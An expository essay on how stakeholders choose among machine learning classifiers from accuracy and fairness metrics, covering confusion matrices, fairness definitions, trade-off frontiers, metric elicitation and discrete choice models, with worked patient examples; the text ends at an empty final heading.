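# How stakeholders choose among machine learning models from their performance metrics, and how the display of the metrics changes the choice

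## The choice between models and the numbers shown to the person choosing

A machine learning classifier sorts cases into categories based on past examples. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to shortlist applicants, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be ill. Before anyone uses such a model, its developers test it on cases with known outcomes and summarize the results in metrics, such as the share of predictions that were right or the difference in error rates between two groups of people.

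Developers usually end up with several candidate models for the same task, each with its own mix of errors. They ordinarily choose among these models themselves, but since about 2019 researchers have also given the choice to other stakeholders, meaning people who deploy a model, use it or live with its decisions. In most of these studies, the stakeholders are paid online participants whom the researchers ask to imagine such a role. Their choice depends both on their priorities and on which metrics they see and in what form, and these two influences are hard to separate.

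### Why one task yields several models

Many classifiers produce a score, often a probability, and a decision threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real cases but raises more false alarms, so one trained model gives stakeholders a range of options to choose from. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats the threshold as a setting to adjust according to how much harm each kind of error does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when this probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour.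 Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means they would accept anywhere from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to three for every two.

Developers can also require a model to treat groups alike on some measure. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), describes imposing this requirement in the training data, in the objective that training optimises, or afterwards in the decision rule, often by giving each group its own threshold. Each level of strictness produces another candidate model. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) proposes a method that trains models under different fairness limits and levels of privacy protection so that stakeholders can compare the results.

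Developers can end up with several equally good models without intending to. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces such models to choices made while building them (the features, the training data, the type of model), to noise in the data and to randomness in training. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of randomness in training by training 1,500 medical image classifiers in batches of 50. Within a batch, the models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their batch. This is partly due to the size of the test sets, since larger differences in accuracy count as ties when there are fewer test cases, but a developer with the same amount of data would have the same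 difficulty telling the models apart.

Ties also occur in working projects. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 5,000 model variants built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each variant listed the 100 tenants facing eviction whom it rated most likely to become homeless. The best random forest and the best logistic regression, two quite different types of model, performed equally well. On average, about 20 of the 100 people on each list later needed homelessness services, which was about 22% of all the tenants who did. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that models that tie in this way may still differ in fairness, robustness or how easily people can explain them.

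### The confusion matrix and its rates

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible results, and the confusion matrix is a table that counts each of them. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and a positive prediction flags the patient for treatment.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (ill and flagged) | 90 | 60 |
| False negatives (ill and missed) | 10 | 40 |
| False positives (healthy but flagged) | 180 | 45 |
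| True negatives (healthy and cleared) | 720 | 855 |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that are right | 81% | 91.5% |
| Error rate: share of all predictions that are wrong | 19% | 8.5% |
| Sensitivity: share of the ill who are flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity: share of the healthy who are cleared | 80% | 95% |
| Precision: share of the flagged who are ill | 33% | 57% |

B's accuracy is more than ten percentage points higher than A's, but its sensitivity is thirty points lower. The reader cannot tell from the table which difference matters more. Accuracy is a poor guide here because so few of the patients are ill. A model that flagged nobody would miss every case but still be 90% accurate, which is more accurate than A and almost as accurate as B.

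The choice between A and B depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If one missed case is as bad as *k* false alarms, Model A's errors are as bad as 10*k* + 180 false alarms and Model B's are as bad as 40*k* + 45. Model A is therefore the better choice when *k* is greater than 4.5, and Model B is better below that.

Choosing a model by accuracy is the same as setting *k* to 1, which treats a missed cancer and a needless treatment as equally harmful. Flores and colleagues prove this and object that hardly anyone holds that view. Yet when they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in over half the papers. The break-even point of 4.5 means treating anyone whose risk is above about 18%, which is within the 5% to 40% range that clinicians gave for ovarian surgery. If those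 clinicians weighed the errors in the patient example as they do in their own work, some would prefer Model A and others Model B, even if they all understood the metrics.

### Fairness between groups

The patients can be divided into two groups of 500, with 50 ill people in each. Model A catches 45 ill people in each group, a sensitivity of 90%. Model B catches 38 in the first group and 22 in the second, so its sensitivity is 76% in the first and 44% in the second. This 32-point gap does not show in its overall sensitivity of 60%.

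Equal opportunity is the fairness condition that a model has the same sensitivity in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). With *Y* for the true outcome, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *G* for the group, it reads:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = 2)

In their credit example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. Of Models A and B, only A meets this condition.

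Demographic parity leaves out the true outcome. It requires only that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = 2)

Disparate impact compares the same two rates as a ratio, which should be at least 0.8 under a common rule of thumb from American law.

A model can meet one of the two conditions and badly fail the other. Suppose that 14 of Model B's 45 false alarms fall in the first group and 31 in the second. B then flags 52 people in one group and 53 in the other, a ratio of 0.98. If a flag is the favourable outcome, B passes the test of demographic parity, but it does so by flagging healthy people in the second group in place of ill ones. Hardt and colleagues objected more generally that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the percentages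 match. They also noted that even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity when the outcome is truly more common in one group than in the other.

Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it relies on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. If doctors used to overlook the illness more often in the second group, the test data list those patients as healthy, and missing them doesn't lower a model's measured sensitivity. Baumann raises the same problem for predictions of reoffending, where police may be more likely to catch reoffenders from some groups than from others. Mathematicians have shown that several common definitions of fairness are in general incompatible, so choosing a fairness metric involves judging which inequality matters.

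### The trade-off curve

With two metrics, each model can be plotted as a point on a chart. If the axes are accuracy and the gap in sensitivity, Model A is at 81% with no gap and Model B is at 91.5% with a gap of 32 points. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of models for which no other candidate is better on one metric without being worse on another. If A and B are the only candidates, both are on it, because B is more accurate but less equal.

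A third model, Model C, has an accuracy of 88% and catches 49 of the 50 ill patients in the first group and 31 of the 50 in the second, a gap of 36 points. Model B is more accurate and more equal, so C is a dominated model, and anyone who cares only about those two metrics can discard it. But C catches 80 of the 100 ill patients, while B catches 60, so C becomes a reasonable choice if overall sensitivity is added to the metrics. Whoever decides which metrics to display therefore partly decides which models look worth considering.

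Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, describe how a public agency might use such a curve. Its analysts narrow thousands of results to a handful, examine the curve for accuracy, fairness and ease of interpretation, and ask stakeholders to settle the remaining trade-off as a value judgement. If the remaining models also have similar scores and similar lists of highest-ranked people, the choice between them may be "essentially arbitrary".

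The curve on the chart is an estimate. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who wants one model for two groups and sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the first group's error, leaving 1 − λ for the second. If 90% of the population belongs to the first group, a planner who counts every person equally sets λ at 0.9, while one who counts the groups equally sets it at 0.5. Each weight corresponds to a point on the true curve, which a planner with limited data can only approximate. The approximation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the total loss is small, so a stakeholder may choose one balance between the groups from a chart and get another in practice. The patient example has the same problem on a small scale. With 50 ill people in each group, Model B's 32-point gap has a margin of error of about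 18 points either way.

### Three true descriptions of the same two models

Few people who have to choose will receive the full table. They are more likely to get a sentence or two, and each of the following is true of Models A and B:

- "Model A is right about 81% of patients, and Model B is right about 91.5%." Most readers of this line would take B.
- "Model A misses 10 of every 100 people who are ill, and Model B misses 40." This one points to A.
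- "Model A finds 90% of the ill in both groups, and Model B finds 76% in one group and 44% in the other." This also points to A, but on grounds of equality, and a reader persuaded by it might reject a model that found more of the ill overall and found them less evenly.

The sentences select different facts. Framing is narrower and states the same fact in different words, as when "91.5% right" becomes "8.5% wrong". Both selection and framing can influence a choice even when every statement is true.

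### Three ways of asking people

Researchers can study which model people prefer by showing them the metrics and asking them to choose. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, did something close to this with 85 people between November 2023 and January 2024. A typical question described a cancer-prediction system and reported that a model trained only on "Race A" was 88% accurate and one trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. It then offered three candidates: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. Participants rated the fairness of each on a seven-point scale. When the separately trained models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the candidate that kept the difference as fairer, even though the one with 88% for both was equally accurate for one race and more accurate for the other.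 The result may not carry over to lay people choosing a model, because participants rated fairness rather than deciding which model to deploy, and the researchers recruited partly through an engineering department's mailing lists. Still, the design is easy to interpret because participants could respond only to the metrics they were shown.

A different approach is to show participants individual predictions instead of metrics, ask them to choose between models, and infer from their choices which metrics matter to them. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed participants ten hypothetical people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 such questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, the researchers could say which fairness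 definition best matched a participant's choices. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, used a similar table of ten job applicants in a survey from December 2022. Each of their 837 participants made 20 choices between two models, from which the researchers estimated the weight that person gave to seven metrics. Participants in such studies don't need to know statistics, but their priorities are harder to infer because changing one prediction among ten can change accuracy, sensitivity and a fairness ratio at once.

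The remaining approach is to explain the metrics to stakeholders and ask which they would choose. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, used diagrams to interview 12 parents and social workers about whether particular fairness conditions ought to hold. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, had 18 people without AI training explore eight fairness metrics for a credit-rating model and rank their top three. In *I think this is fair* (2025), by the same research group, 26 participants also chose which personal characteristics to protect and how large a gap to tolerate. Participants in such studies give reasons for their answers, but the answers depend on how well the metrics were explained, and someone still has to find a model that meets the chosen condition and decide what to give up for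 it.

The three approaches are not interchangeable. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity fitted their participants' choices best, but none of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* ranked it first. The studies differ in much besides the method, including the scenario and the menu of metrics. The most popular first choice in *EARN Fairness*, with seven votes, was a variant of demographic parity that compares groups only among people alike in some relevant respect, such as credit history. Srivastava's participants did not have that option. Luo and colleagues argue that inferring people's preferred metrics from the models they choose can misstate what they think is fair, because they don't see the metrics when choosing. The opposite risk is that people endorse a definition in the abstract but dislike the decisions it produces.

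### Choosing a model and trusting a prediction

These questions are about choosing a model by its record over many cases, which is different from trusting its prediction in one case. The record may be a poor guide to that case. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the 50 models in a batch could be statistically tied on accuracy and still disagree about individual patients. With one type of model, at least one of the 50 disagreed with the others on half of the breast ultrasound images, compared with 1.2% of blood cell images for another type. Cheng and colleagues gave participants one view for comparing groups and another for comparing pairs of individual cases. Participants who leaned slightly towards one group condition agreed on little when they compared individuals. Trust also depends on other factors, including visual design, according to *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023).

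In the patient example, a doctor who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm should pick Model A. The doctor should also expect two out of every three patients whom Model A flags to be healthy.

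## What a choice between two models reveals, in theory

A doctor who knows how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm can work out which model to pick. Researchers who study stakeholders' choices do the reverse and try to infer a person's priorities from the model they pick. In the patient example, a single choice of Model A over Model B shows only that the doctor thinks a missed case is worse than 4.5 false alarms. The doctor could think it is as bad as 5 false alarms or 50, and narrowing this down takes choices between more pairs of models.

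*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) gave the name metric elicitation to the task of finding the metric a person implicitly uses by asking which of two classifiers, or two confusion matrices, the person prefers. The method uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they score things on an absolute scale. Economists have long inferred preferences from what people buy at given prices. Models in a comparison have no prices, so the method relies on the geometry of the confusion matrices that classifiers can achieve.

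### From a metric to a decision threshold

A confusion matrix has four cells, but the share of patients who are ill is the same for every model tested on the same data. The true positives therefore fix the false negatives, and the true negatives fix the false positives. That leaves two free numbers, and the simplest metric is a weighted sum of them. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, who ran the first test of the method with people, write it as:

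φ = *a* · TN + (1 − *a*) · TP

TP and TN are shares of all patients, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. When *a* is 0.5, the metric ranks models in the same order as accuracy. A smaller *a* puts more weight on identifying ill patients. The ratio (1 − *a*)/*a* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case, or *k* in the patient example.

Each value of *a* corresponds to one decision threshold. Take a patient whose probability of illness is *p*. Flagging this patient adds 1 − *a* to the metric if the patient is ill, an expected gain of (1 − *a*)*p*. Clearing the patient adds *a* if the patient is healthy, an expected gain of *a*(1 − *p*). Flagging is better when (1 − *a*)*p* > *a*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *a*. If the estimated probabilities are right, a person with weight *a* will prefer the classifier that flags everyone whose risk is above *a*, so a researcher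 can find the weight by finding the threshold that person likes best.

Suppose the answer is *a* = 0.125, meaning that this person considers a missed case seven times as bad as a false alarm. Model A scores 0.125 × 0.720 + 0.875 × 0.090, or 0.169, and Model B scores 0.159, so this person should choose A. If the developers could move the threshold freely, they should flag every patient whose risk is at least 12.5%.

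Some common metrics are not weighted sums. The F-measure, for example, divides one weighted sum by another. Hiranandani and colleagues extend the method to such metrics by searching for the classifiers the person considers best and worst, then finding the formula that fits both.

### Finding the threshold in twenty questions

The search for a linear metric works like looking up a word in a dictionary by repeatedly opening it in the middle. In the version that Ali and colleagues used, the steps are:

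1. Start with the thresholds from 0 to 1 and mark five of them, namely the two ends and the three quarter points (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1).
2. Compute the confusion matrix that each of the five gives on the test data.
3. Ask the person to compare each matrix with its neighbour, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the interval that must contain the favourite. If the person likes 0.5 better than both its neighbours, keep 0.25 to 0.75. If the favourite lies lower, keep 0 to 0.5, and if it lies higher, keep 0.5 to 1.
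5. Repeat with the shorter interval until it is no wider than the chosen tolerance, and report its midpoint.

For anyone with a linear metric, discarding half the interval is safe because the discarded half contains no second peak. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the appeal of the results to such a person rises steadily as the threshold approaches *a* and falls steadily beyond it.

For a person with *a* = 0.125, the search keeps 0 to 0.5, then 0 to 0.25, then 0.063 to 0.188, and so on. Ali and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.05. Four halvings leave an interval of 0.0625, which is too wide, so the search needs five halvings and 20 questions. Each further halving of the tolerance adds only four questions. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth, although another method might still need fewer questions in each round.

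### Wrong answers

People make mistakes, and the theory allows for mistakes of one kind. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person may answer wrongly when two matrices differ in value by less than some small amount δ, and always answers correctly otherwise. The error in the recovered weights is then at most

√2 · ε + *C* · √δ

where ε is the tolerance and *C* depends on how many patients have estimated risks close to the person's threshold. If few do, moving the threshold hardly changes the matrix, *C* is large and the guarantee is weak. The square root also matters. To halve that part of the error, a person has to discriminate four times as finely.

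This guarantee does not cover mistakes on pairs that differ clearly. Suppose a person whose true ratio is 7 to 1 mistakenly prefers the results at 0.5 to those at 0.25 in the first round. The search is then limited to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so the ratio it reports will be below 3 to 1 however carefully the person answers the other questions. The procedure also continues when the answers fit no linear metric, as when someone prefers both neighbours of a threshold to the threshold itself. In that case, the algorithm treats the results as more appealing at higher thresholds.

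Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search with answers that a computer generated from a known metric. They express a metric's weights as an angle, and on a dataset of 19,020 cases the search recovered all 28 metrics they tried to within 0.11 radians. It did worse on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, and it often failed on both datasets when they set the tolerance at 0.02. A finite test set yields a limited number of different confusion matrices, and the search gets stuck at the nearest one.

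### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali and colleagues tried the method on ten people over video calls. Each participant imagined choosing the system that a doctor would use to diagnose cancer. The researchers trained one model on half of a set of 699 breast cancer cases and computed its confusion matrix at each threshold on the other half. Participants saw two matrices at a time, as flow charts and bar charts with numbers out of 100, and clicked on the one they preferred. Once the search settled on a weight, the program showed 15 randomly chosen pairs without a break, and the researchers counted how often the participant chose the matrix that scored higher on the recovered metric.

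| Weight on true negatives (*a*) | Cost ratio it implies | Participants | Agreement on the 15 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 to 1 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7 to 1 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 to 1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 | 87% |

All ten considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but by very different amounts. If they applied the same weights to the patient example, eight would choose Model A and the two at the bottom of the table would choose Model B.

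The results are less precise than they look, because a search with five halvings can only return multiples of 1/64. The values 0.125 and 0.141 are therefore neighbours, and the six people who received them may not differ at all. When *a* is low, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot, so a result of 0.031 covers every ratio from about 20:1 to 63:1.

The agreement is harder to judge. Over all ten people, the metrics matched 136 of 150 choices, while coin tosses would have matched about 75. But a simple rule such as "always take the model that misses fewer cancers" might also have matched most of the choices, since everyone leaned that way. Ali and colleagues had no baseline and say that without one nobody can tell how effective the method is. They suggest comparing the method with each person's own guess at the cost ratio.

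They also do not report how far apart the matrices in the questions were. In the last round of the search, neighbouring thresholds are 1/64 apart. The test half held about 350 patients, so even if their estimated risks had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, only five or six would have fallen between two such thresholds. A good classifier puts fewer patients in the middle of that range than near its ends. Some of the late questions may therefore have offered matrices that differed by only a patient or two in a hundred, or not at all, and the answers to those would be close to guesses. In the 15 further questions, a pair in which one model was better on both counts would have produced agreement whatever weight the search had found.

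In interviews afterwards, every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two matrices than to name a ratio. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, and it does show why a researcher might prefer comparisons to direct questions. But we would also expect these answers if some participants had no definite ratio in mind. The search returns a number even for someone who clicks at random, so only the further questions can show whether a participant had a definite ratio.

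The participants were aged 25 to 28. All had finished college, six had a higher degree, and half had no knowledge of machine learning. With this sample, the study tested whether the procedure can run with real people more than it measured how patients or doctors weigh errors.

### Group fairness, costs and rewards

Later versions of metric elicitation add terms to the metric. In 2020 Hiranandani and other colleagues added terms that penalise large differences in accuracy between groups, so that a person's answers also show how much overall accuracy they would give up for equality. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added properties that no confusion matrix contains, such as a model's price or response time. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) presents a related procedure for classifiers that may return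 several possible labels when the correct one is uncertain.

The number of questions grows with the number of terms in the metric. Bhateja and colleagues run a separate search for the ratio of each weight to the weight on one class's accuracy. With two classes and two costs or rewards, there are three ratios to find. At their tolerance of 0.001, each ratio takes ten halvings of four questions each, or 120 questions in all. Three classes and three costs or rewards took 200. At the looser tolerance that Ali and colleagues used, the same two cases would take 60 and 100 questions, which is still a lot for one person to answer in one sitting.

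Bhateja and colleagues simulated both the data and the answers to those questions, and they chose a convenient shape for the trade-off between accuracy and cost. The search recovered the true weights almost exactly, which confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. It doesn't answer the question from 2022 of whether people answer consistently enough for the method to be useful. Bhateja and colleagues warn that practitioners may be unsure of their own preferences, and recommend first giving them a survey that makes them think about what matters to them. The method also requires each additional unit of a feature to help or hurt by the same amount. It would fail for a feature like the length of a chatbot's answer, where more is better up to a point and worse after that.

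### When the same person answers differently

Another way to deal with mistakes is to build them into the model of choice. A discrete choice model is a statistical model that estimates metric weights from repeated picks between options, where a metric weight is how much a person's choices respond to a change in one metric while the others stay fixed. The most common version is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It gives each candidate model a value *V*, such as

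*V* = β₁ · sensitivity + β₂ · specificity

and adds a random term for everything else that affects the choice. With the usual assumption about how the random terms vary, the probability of choosing Model A over Model B is

Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*_B − *V*_A))

When the two values are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. As A's advantage grows, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Someone may therefore choose the model they value less even when the two values are far apart. The theory of metric elicitation rules out such a choice.

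Suppose β₁ is 0.07 and β₂ is 0.09 for each percentage point. Model A's sensitivity is 30 points higher than Model B's and its specificity is 15 points lower, so its advantage is 0.07 × 30 − 0.09 × 15, or 0.75, and the person chooses A 68% of the time. If both weights were four times as large, the advantage would be 3 and the person would choose A 95% of the time. The person would choose more consistently but have the same priorities, because the ratio of the weights would not change.

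A researcher cannot tell from choices alone how strongly people care about the metrics and how consistently they answer, so only the ratios between the metrics' weights are meaningful. If all the weights shrink when the researcher changes the display, people may care about the metrics as much as before but be more confused.

Interpreting the ratio of the weights also requires knowing how common the illness is. In the example, the weights are 0.07 for a point of sensitivity and 0.09 for a point of specificity. There are nine times as many healthy patients as ill ones, so a point of specificity represents nine times as many patients as a point of sensitivity. Per patient, this person weighs a missed case seven times as heavily as a false alarm, even though the weight on specificity is larger. That conversion is right only if the person knew how rare the illness was and took it into account.

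Some weights cannot be estimated from choices. Accuracy and error rate add up to 100%, so no set of choices can show that a person cares about one and not the other. The same problem affects accuracy, sensitivity and specificity when the share of ill patients is fixed, because any two of them determine the third. Pooled answers from many people are also ambiguous. If 68% of the picks go to A, everyone may be wavering between A and B, or 68% of people may be certain of A and the rest certain of B. Telling these cases apart requires several picks from each person.

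The formula also extends to longer menus, where each model's share is proportional to exp(*V*). Suppose developers add a near copy of Model A to a menu on which A gets 68% of the picks and B gets 32%. The basic logit model keeps the odds between A and B fixed whatever else is on offer, so it predicts 40% each for A and its copy and 19% for B. One would instead expect the two copies to split A's share, leaving B with 32%. More elaborate versions relax the assumption of fixed odds.

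### Models that are worse for both groups but more equal

Removing dominated models before anyone sees the menu simplifies it, but whether this is harmless depends on which metrics are used to compare the models. Suppose Model D makes errors on 10% of one group and 20% of another, and Model E makes errors on 22% of both. If the metrics are the two error rates, D dominates E, since both groups are better off under D. But E stays on the trade-off curve in a chart of overall accuracy against the gap between groups, because its gap is zero.

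Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Algorithm Design*. They assume that people prefer one model to another if its error for each group and the gap between those errors are no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. Preferences may otherwise differ. A utilitarian minimises total error, a follower of John Rawls minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the gap. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result beats under this assumption. Every point on it is the best choice for somebody whose preferences satisfy the assumption.

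Liang and colleagues show that a simple formula is enough to trace out the frontier:

*w* = −γ₁*e*₁ − γ₂*e*₂ − γ₃|*e*₁ − *e*₂|

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the two groups, and the γs are weights on each group's accuracy and on equality. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, Model D scores −30 − 10γ₃ and Model E scores −44, so anyone whose γ₃ is above 1.4 prefers E, even though it is worse for both groups.

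Whether such a sacrifice can make sense depends on the data the algorithm uses. Suppose a hospital records the symptoms of rich patients more accurately than those of poor patients. Even the algorithm that serves poor patients best may then make fewer errors on the rich. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed. Past a certain point, narrowing the gap requires making more errors on both groups, so the frontier includes models that do this. Inputs are group-balanced when the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. An algorithm in between can then equalise the errors by shifting accuracy from one group to the other, so nobody who shares the basic assumption has a reason to harm both. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets, one group-skewed and the other a borderline case of balance.

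Before developers shorten a menu that includes Model E, they can check whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. If the inputs are balanced, there is an achievable model that is at least as good as E for each group, at least as equal between groups, and better in at least one of these respects. The developers should find that model and offer it. If the inputs are skewed, there may be no such model, and removing E would prevent people from choosing higher errors in exchange for equality.

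There is still a serious case for deleting E. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to "levelling down", achieving equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. It reports running the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and finding that performance fell when the code enforced equal rates between groups. A model like E can therefore reach a menu because a toolkit produced it, without anyone having judged equality to be worth the loss in performance. The paper proposes methods that improve results for disadvantaged groups without harming others. But its objection depends on which values should take priority, and a developer who deletes E without telling the stakeholders has decided that for them.

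It is unclear how many people would choose a model like E. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on sharing money by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, published in 2007, in which 31% of subjects chose divisions that were more equal but left both people worse off, or one worse off and the other no better off. The same economists' earlier working paper, *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (2005), gives some reason to treat that figure with caution. They had 58 people at Berkeley make 50 decisions each about dividing tokens between themselves and a stranger, and designed the options so that a more equal division usually meant throwing tokens away. Excluding the few allocations that wasted money for both people, 29% of the rest cost one person money without benefiting the other.

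Most of that waste did not serve equality. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the stranger was the one who got less, and the result was usually more unequal. The chooser gave up money in only about 8% of all the allocations that the economists kept, and every one of those reduced inequality. So some people do give up money for equality that benefits nobody, but they were dividing their own money, which is very different from choosing a diagnostic model for two groups of patients.

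The basic assumption may also fail in the opposite direction. Participants in Tong and colleagues' study tended to rate a model that kept an accuracy gap between two races as fairer than one that was 88% accurate for both. If they would also choose the unequal model, their preferences fall outside those that Liang and colleagues consider, and developers who removed that model would be overruling them too.

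### Whether the trade-off has to be linear

Metric elicitation, the basic logit model and the formula for the frontier all add up weighted terms. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both fairness and accuracy must combine them this way.

The argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of different people. Kinney imagines one single-minded judge for each metric, who cares only about that metric and values its possible results by a utility function *u*. The judges face lotteries, meaning situations in which nobody yet knows how a model will score. The key condition is that if every judge is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall evaluation must be indifferent too. It follows that the overall value of a model has the form

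value = *c* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

with one weight for each metric. The reason is fairly simple. Under the condition, the overall value of a lottery can depend only on the expected utilities of the judges. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages those utilities and also averages the overall value, and a function that always turns averages into averages is a weighted sum plus a constant.

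The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether Kinney's condition is reasonable. Suppose an agency has to order a model from one of two suppliers before seeing it. The first supplier's model is equally likely to be both accurate and fair or to be neither. The second supplier's model is equally likely to be accurate but unfair or fair but inaccurate. The judge of accuracy and the judge of fairness each see a 50% chance of success from either supplier, so the condition requires the agency to be indifferent. But an agency that can only use a model with both qualities should prefer the first supplier, while one that mainly fears a model with neither should prefer the second. Both preferences seem reasonable, and the condition rules them out by assumption.

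Kinney answers that the list of utility functions may include some that depend on several metrics at once, such as a term for being both accurate and fair. The theorem still holds, but it now restricts the ranking of models very little, because any ranking rule is linear if the rule itself is a term on the list. Liang and colleagues' frontier has a milder example. The larger of two error rates equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, so the Rawlsian rule of minimising the larger rate is linear once the gap is on the list.

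Kinney also discusses an objection from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Two lotteries can look equally good to everyone in advance although only one of them risks leaving somebody very badly off, and a group might reasonably avoid that one. Kinney accepts this for real people but replies that the single-minded judges are imaginary, so nobody suffers if one of them does badly. That reply undercuts part of Kinney's case for the condition, which is that it gives every judge's interests equal consideration, because imaginary judges have no claim to that. The reply is also weaker when the metrics are the error rates of particular groups, because those metrics represent real people. Kinney also notes that a linear rule does not follow from a different condition, under which the overall evaluation must follow the judges only when they all strictly prefer the same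 lottery.

The weighted sum is a reasonable default for people who don't think that one metric matters more when another is low. It adds up the utilities of the metrics, not the metrics themselves. Kinney's framework therefore allows for someone who cares a great deal about raising accuracy from 70% to 80% but hardly at all about raising it from 95% to 96%. The search by Hiranandani and colleagues can still find such a person's favourite threshold if their preference across thresholds has a single peak, but the cost ratio it gives then holds only near that threshold.

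Kinney gives no rule for setting the weights and leaves them to moral and political debate. The weights also depend on the units of each measure. In an example using COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, one accuracy measure is −0.740 and an equal-opportunity measure is −0.145. The accuracy measure can fall without limit, but the equal-opportunity measure can't go below −1, so giving them equal weights would not make them equally important.

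### Which models are on the frontier

People's choices can reveal only the priorities that the models on offer allow them to express. If the best compromises are missing, a person may seem to value accuracy over fairness only because the fair models on offer were poor. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) give developers a way to check whether any are missing. They consider every possible rule for making yes-or-no decisions from a given set of data, and ask which offer the best trade-off between the decision-maker's goals and fairness to groups.

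Every rule on the frontier sets a cut-off for each group and applies it to the estimated probability of success. To see why, suppose a bank approves some applicants from a group while rejecting others in that group who are more likely to repay. If fairness depends only on the share of applicants approved, the bank can swap an approved applicant for a rejected one with better prospects, which raises its profit without changing its fairness score. It can keep swapping until the approved applicants in the group are exactly those above some cut-off.

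Developers can therefore trace the frontier without training thousands of models. They try many cut-offs for each group and keep the combinations that no other combination beats. Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 cut-offs for each of two groups, each in two versions, which made four million rules. The calculation needs only the distribution of probabilities within each group. The frontier is the same whether developers build fairness into the data, the training or the final decision. The main limitation is that the rule may treat groups differently, which the law may forbid. Even a model that does not use group membership can sometimes reconstruct it from other information.

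For metric elicitation, this means that metrics are still linked to thresholds when fairness is included, but with two groups there are two thresholds to find. When the fairness score measures how much a decision helps or harms the people it affects, the best rule for a group may have an upper cut-off. The bank would then approve applicants who are less likely to repay and reject those who are more likely to, which critics call cherry-picking. The profit and fairness scores don't show that a model works this way, so a stakeholder who sees only those scores might choose it and object on learning how it works.

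### What the theory takes for granted

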